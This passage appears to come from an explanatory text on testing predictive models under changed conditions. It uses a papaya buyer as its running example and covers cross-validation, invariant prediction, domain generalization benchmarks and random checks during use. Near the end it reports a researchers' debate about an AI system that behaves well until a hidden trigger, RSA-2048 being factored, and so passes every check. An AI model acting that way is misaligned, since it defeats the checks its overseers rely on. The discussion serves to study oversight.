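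In *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated the Amazon experiment and added a case where the model had to predict for a separate region. Matching distances worked well except in that case, where even the matched and regional splits overestimated accuracy. Placing test points far from training points cannot reproduce conditions absent from the sample. They recommend reporting accuracy only for the part of the map that resembles the training data, and agree with Wadoux and colleagues that only a probability sample gives an unbiased estimate.

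The papaya buyer can similarly combine two tests to estimate the rule's error on future purchases. If the rule errs on 14% of fruit from familiar stalls and 30% of fruit from stalls left out of training, and three in ten purchases will be at new stalls, the expected error is 0.7 × 14% + 0.3 × 30% = 18.8%.

For maps of where species live, Koldasbayeva (2025) found that blocks as wide as the distance over which observations resemble each other removed most of the optimism. The recommended final step is a test on data from elsewhere and from a later period. A test of place alone would miss a change over time, and the records of carbon and water from measuring towers show that the two can differ considerably. For these records, Fries and colleagues estimated how much of the rise in error remained after weighting had removed differences in the inputs:

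| | Later years, same sites | Randomly chosen new sites | Warmest sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error for water loss (0.01 mm per hour) | 3.9 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| Error that 90% of test cases stay below | 6.4 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Rise due to a changed link, water loss | 14% | 8% | 21% |
| Rise due to a changed link, carbon uptake by plants | 14% | 17% | 2% |

The first two rows give the best result among the methods compared. The link to water loss changed least at the random new sites, but the link to carbon uptake changed least at the warmest ones, although a second way of weighting raised that change from 2% to 8%. So no single kind of split can substitute for the others. The second row also shows why a grouped test should report the worst groups as well as the typical one.

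### Training across several environments

If a sample covers several seasons or places, the learner can also use the differences between them during training. Machine-learning researchers call the data from each season or place an environment or domain. In *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) look for columns whose link to the label is the same in every environment.

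Suppose fruit of the same softness, picked in the same weather, tastes the same in two valleys, but the valleys differ in their mix of softness and picking weather. In the first valley, 60% of the fruit is soft and growers pick 80% of it in dry weather. In the second, 20% is soft and they pick half in dry weather.

| Columns used | Fruit compared | Tasty in first valley | Tasty in second valley |
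|---|---|---|---|
| Softness | Soft | 78% | 60% |
| Weather | Picked dry | 62% | 34% |
| Softness and weather | Soft, picked dry | 90% | 90% |

Only the pair of columns gives the same link in both valleys. The method tests every set of columns, rejects those whose link clearly differs between valleys, and keeps the columns shared by all the remaining sets. Peters and colleagues prove that, apart from statistical error, the set of the label's direct causes will be among those remaining if the environments don't act on the label directly. They also mostly assume that no hidden factor affects the label. A blight that spoiled the taste of fruit in one valley without changing its softness would break the first condition.

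The environments also have to differ in the conditions that could break the rule, such as the weather. If the buyer had visited both valleys only in dry weather, 90% of soft fruit would have been tasty in each. A rule based on softness alone would then have passed the test but failed in the rains. A later method, invariant risk minimization, applies the same idea to neural networks by searching for features on which the same simple classifier is best in every environment.

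Worst-group training instead aims to make the largest error in any group as small as possible. In the earlier example, 80% of the fruit in the notebook is from the dry season and the assistant can judge only softness. If the assistant buys all soft fruit, the error is 21.2% over the whole notebook but 50% in the wet season. If the assistant tosses a coin to decide whether to buy each soft papaya, the error is 38% in both seasons. This lowers the worst-season error by 12 points but raises the average error over the notebook by almost 17. The error stays at 38% for any mixture of the two seasons, but it could be higher in a third kind of season that the notebook doesn't contain.

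Pooling all the environments has been hard to beat. In their 2020 paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed, a shared benchmark for methods meant to work in unseen environments. They trained 45,900 networks on seven collections of images, leaving out one environment at a time. Carefully tuned ordinary training on the pooled data did as well as the specialized methods. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, its accuracy averaged 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published method. They also noted that earlier comparisons often didn't say how researchers had chosen their settings. Choosing settings with labels from the test environment uses information that wouldn't be available in practice.

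Later results mostly agree. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites a finding from the same year that a better-tuned version of ordinary training beat all recent special methods on DomainBed. Its theory favours predictions that depend on the environment when the records identify it, as with the separate rules for the valley and the coast. These image collections may now be too easy, though. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), their environments are not well separated, and the pictures may already be in the training data of large pretrained models.

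Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, compared nine methods, including ordinary training, on data that combine signals such as video and sound. They trained 7,402 networks and added a reference model that learned from the target environment itself:

| Task | Ordinary training | Best special method | Trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
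| Actions in unfamiliar kitchens (video and sound) | 59.8% | 64.9% | 71.1% |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoon figures (video and sound) | 68.9% | 71.0% | 92.8% |
| Faults in electric motors | 69.9% | 78.2% | 99.9% |
| Positive or negative opinions | 65.6% | 66.6% | 75.2% |

Dong and colleagues call the gains marginal. That description fits the second and fourth rows better than the other two, and the MOOSA method beat ordinary training in all four. But the third column shows the best method for each task, and nobody knows in advance which method that will be. The method that came first in the kitchens came last on the motors. In every row, labelled data from the target helped more than any choice of method.

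Worst-group training did not help with the tower records either. The 90th-percentile error across the warmest sites was 10 for water loss, compared with 9 for the same kind of network with ordinary training.

If a shortcut works in every training environment, nothing in the training data shows that it is unreliable. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalization Under Sampling Pattern Shifts in Irregular Time Series*, used recordings from motion sensors to recognise what people were doing. They kept a fifth of the readings and varied only which ones they kept. Accuracy fell from 80% to 54% when some sensors supplied more readings than others. They then linked the pattern of readings to the activity in all training environments and reversed the link in the test. For this reason, existing specialised methods improved only slightly on ordinary training. Their own method deletes readings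 at random during training and learns from the version on which the network does worst. It was more robust than the existing methods, but the researcher must suspect the shortcut beforehand.

### Checking a rule on a random draw from its use

The training sample doesn't have to match the target if the buyer can check the finished rule on fruit that does. In a 2020 online debate between two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger argued that the useful guarantee comes from being able to check a model's answers at randomly chosen moments while it is in use. Rohin Shah replied that this was an ordinary held-out test, since the checked and unchecked cases are random draws from the same distribution. They agreed that the safety guarantee comes from the match between the checked cases and use. A match between training and use instead makes the model likely to do well in the check.

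Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of papayas needed to test a rule fixed beforehand. With ln(2/0.01)/(2 × 0.05²), or 1,060, papayas drawn at random from the target population, the measured error is within five percentage points of the true error with 99% probability. This holds whether the rule came from a dry-season notebook, a neighbour or a guess. A buyer who tests "soft means tasty" on wet-season fruit will find an error of about 50% and learn not to use the rule, although the test doesn't improve it.

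The check must include fruit that the rule rejects, or the buyer will never discover the good papayas it misses.

Hubinger noted that random checks give assurance only about average performance. If a model makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 cases, a check of 1,060 cases has about a 10% chance of including one.

### When conditions change after the check

A check in March applies to fruit like that on sale in March. If the rains begin in April, the buyer needs new checks, and detecting the change takes time. Suppose the buyer tastes randomly chosen papayas in batches of 20 and raises an alarm if the rule is wrong about at least seven. About 1.5% of batches would cause a false alarm at the dry-season error rate of 14%, and 94% would raise the alarm at the wet-season rate of 50%. But a buyer who tastes one randomly chosen papaya a day would need almost three weeks of wet-season fruit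 to fill a batch.

Checks also fail if whoever produces the answers can tell when a check is coming. A seller who knows which day the inspector comes can put out better fruit that morning. Hubinger and Shah discussed an AI system that behaves well until somebody factors RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors are unknown, and so could pass every check before then. Hubinger suggested that checkers could ask for the reasoning behind each answer and reject answers that depended on such a signal. Shah objected that this relies on people being convinced only by true answers, and Hubinger shared the concern.

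Even a sound test gives late results when it takes time to learn the label. The lender in the Spanish data counted a borrower as a defaulter after three months of missed payments, so its newest complete results cover people who borrowed at least three months earlier.
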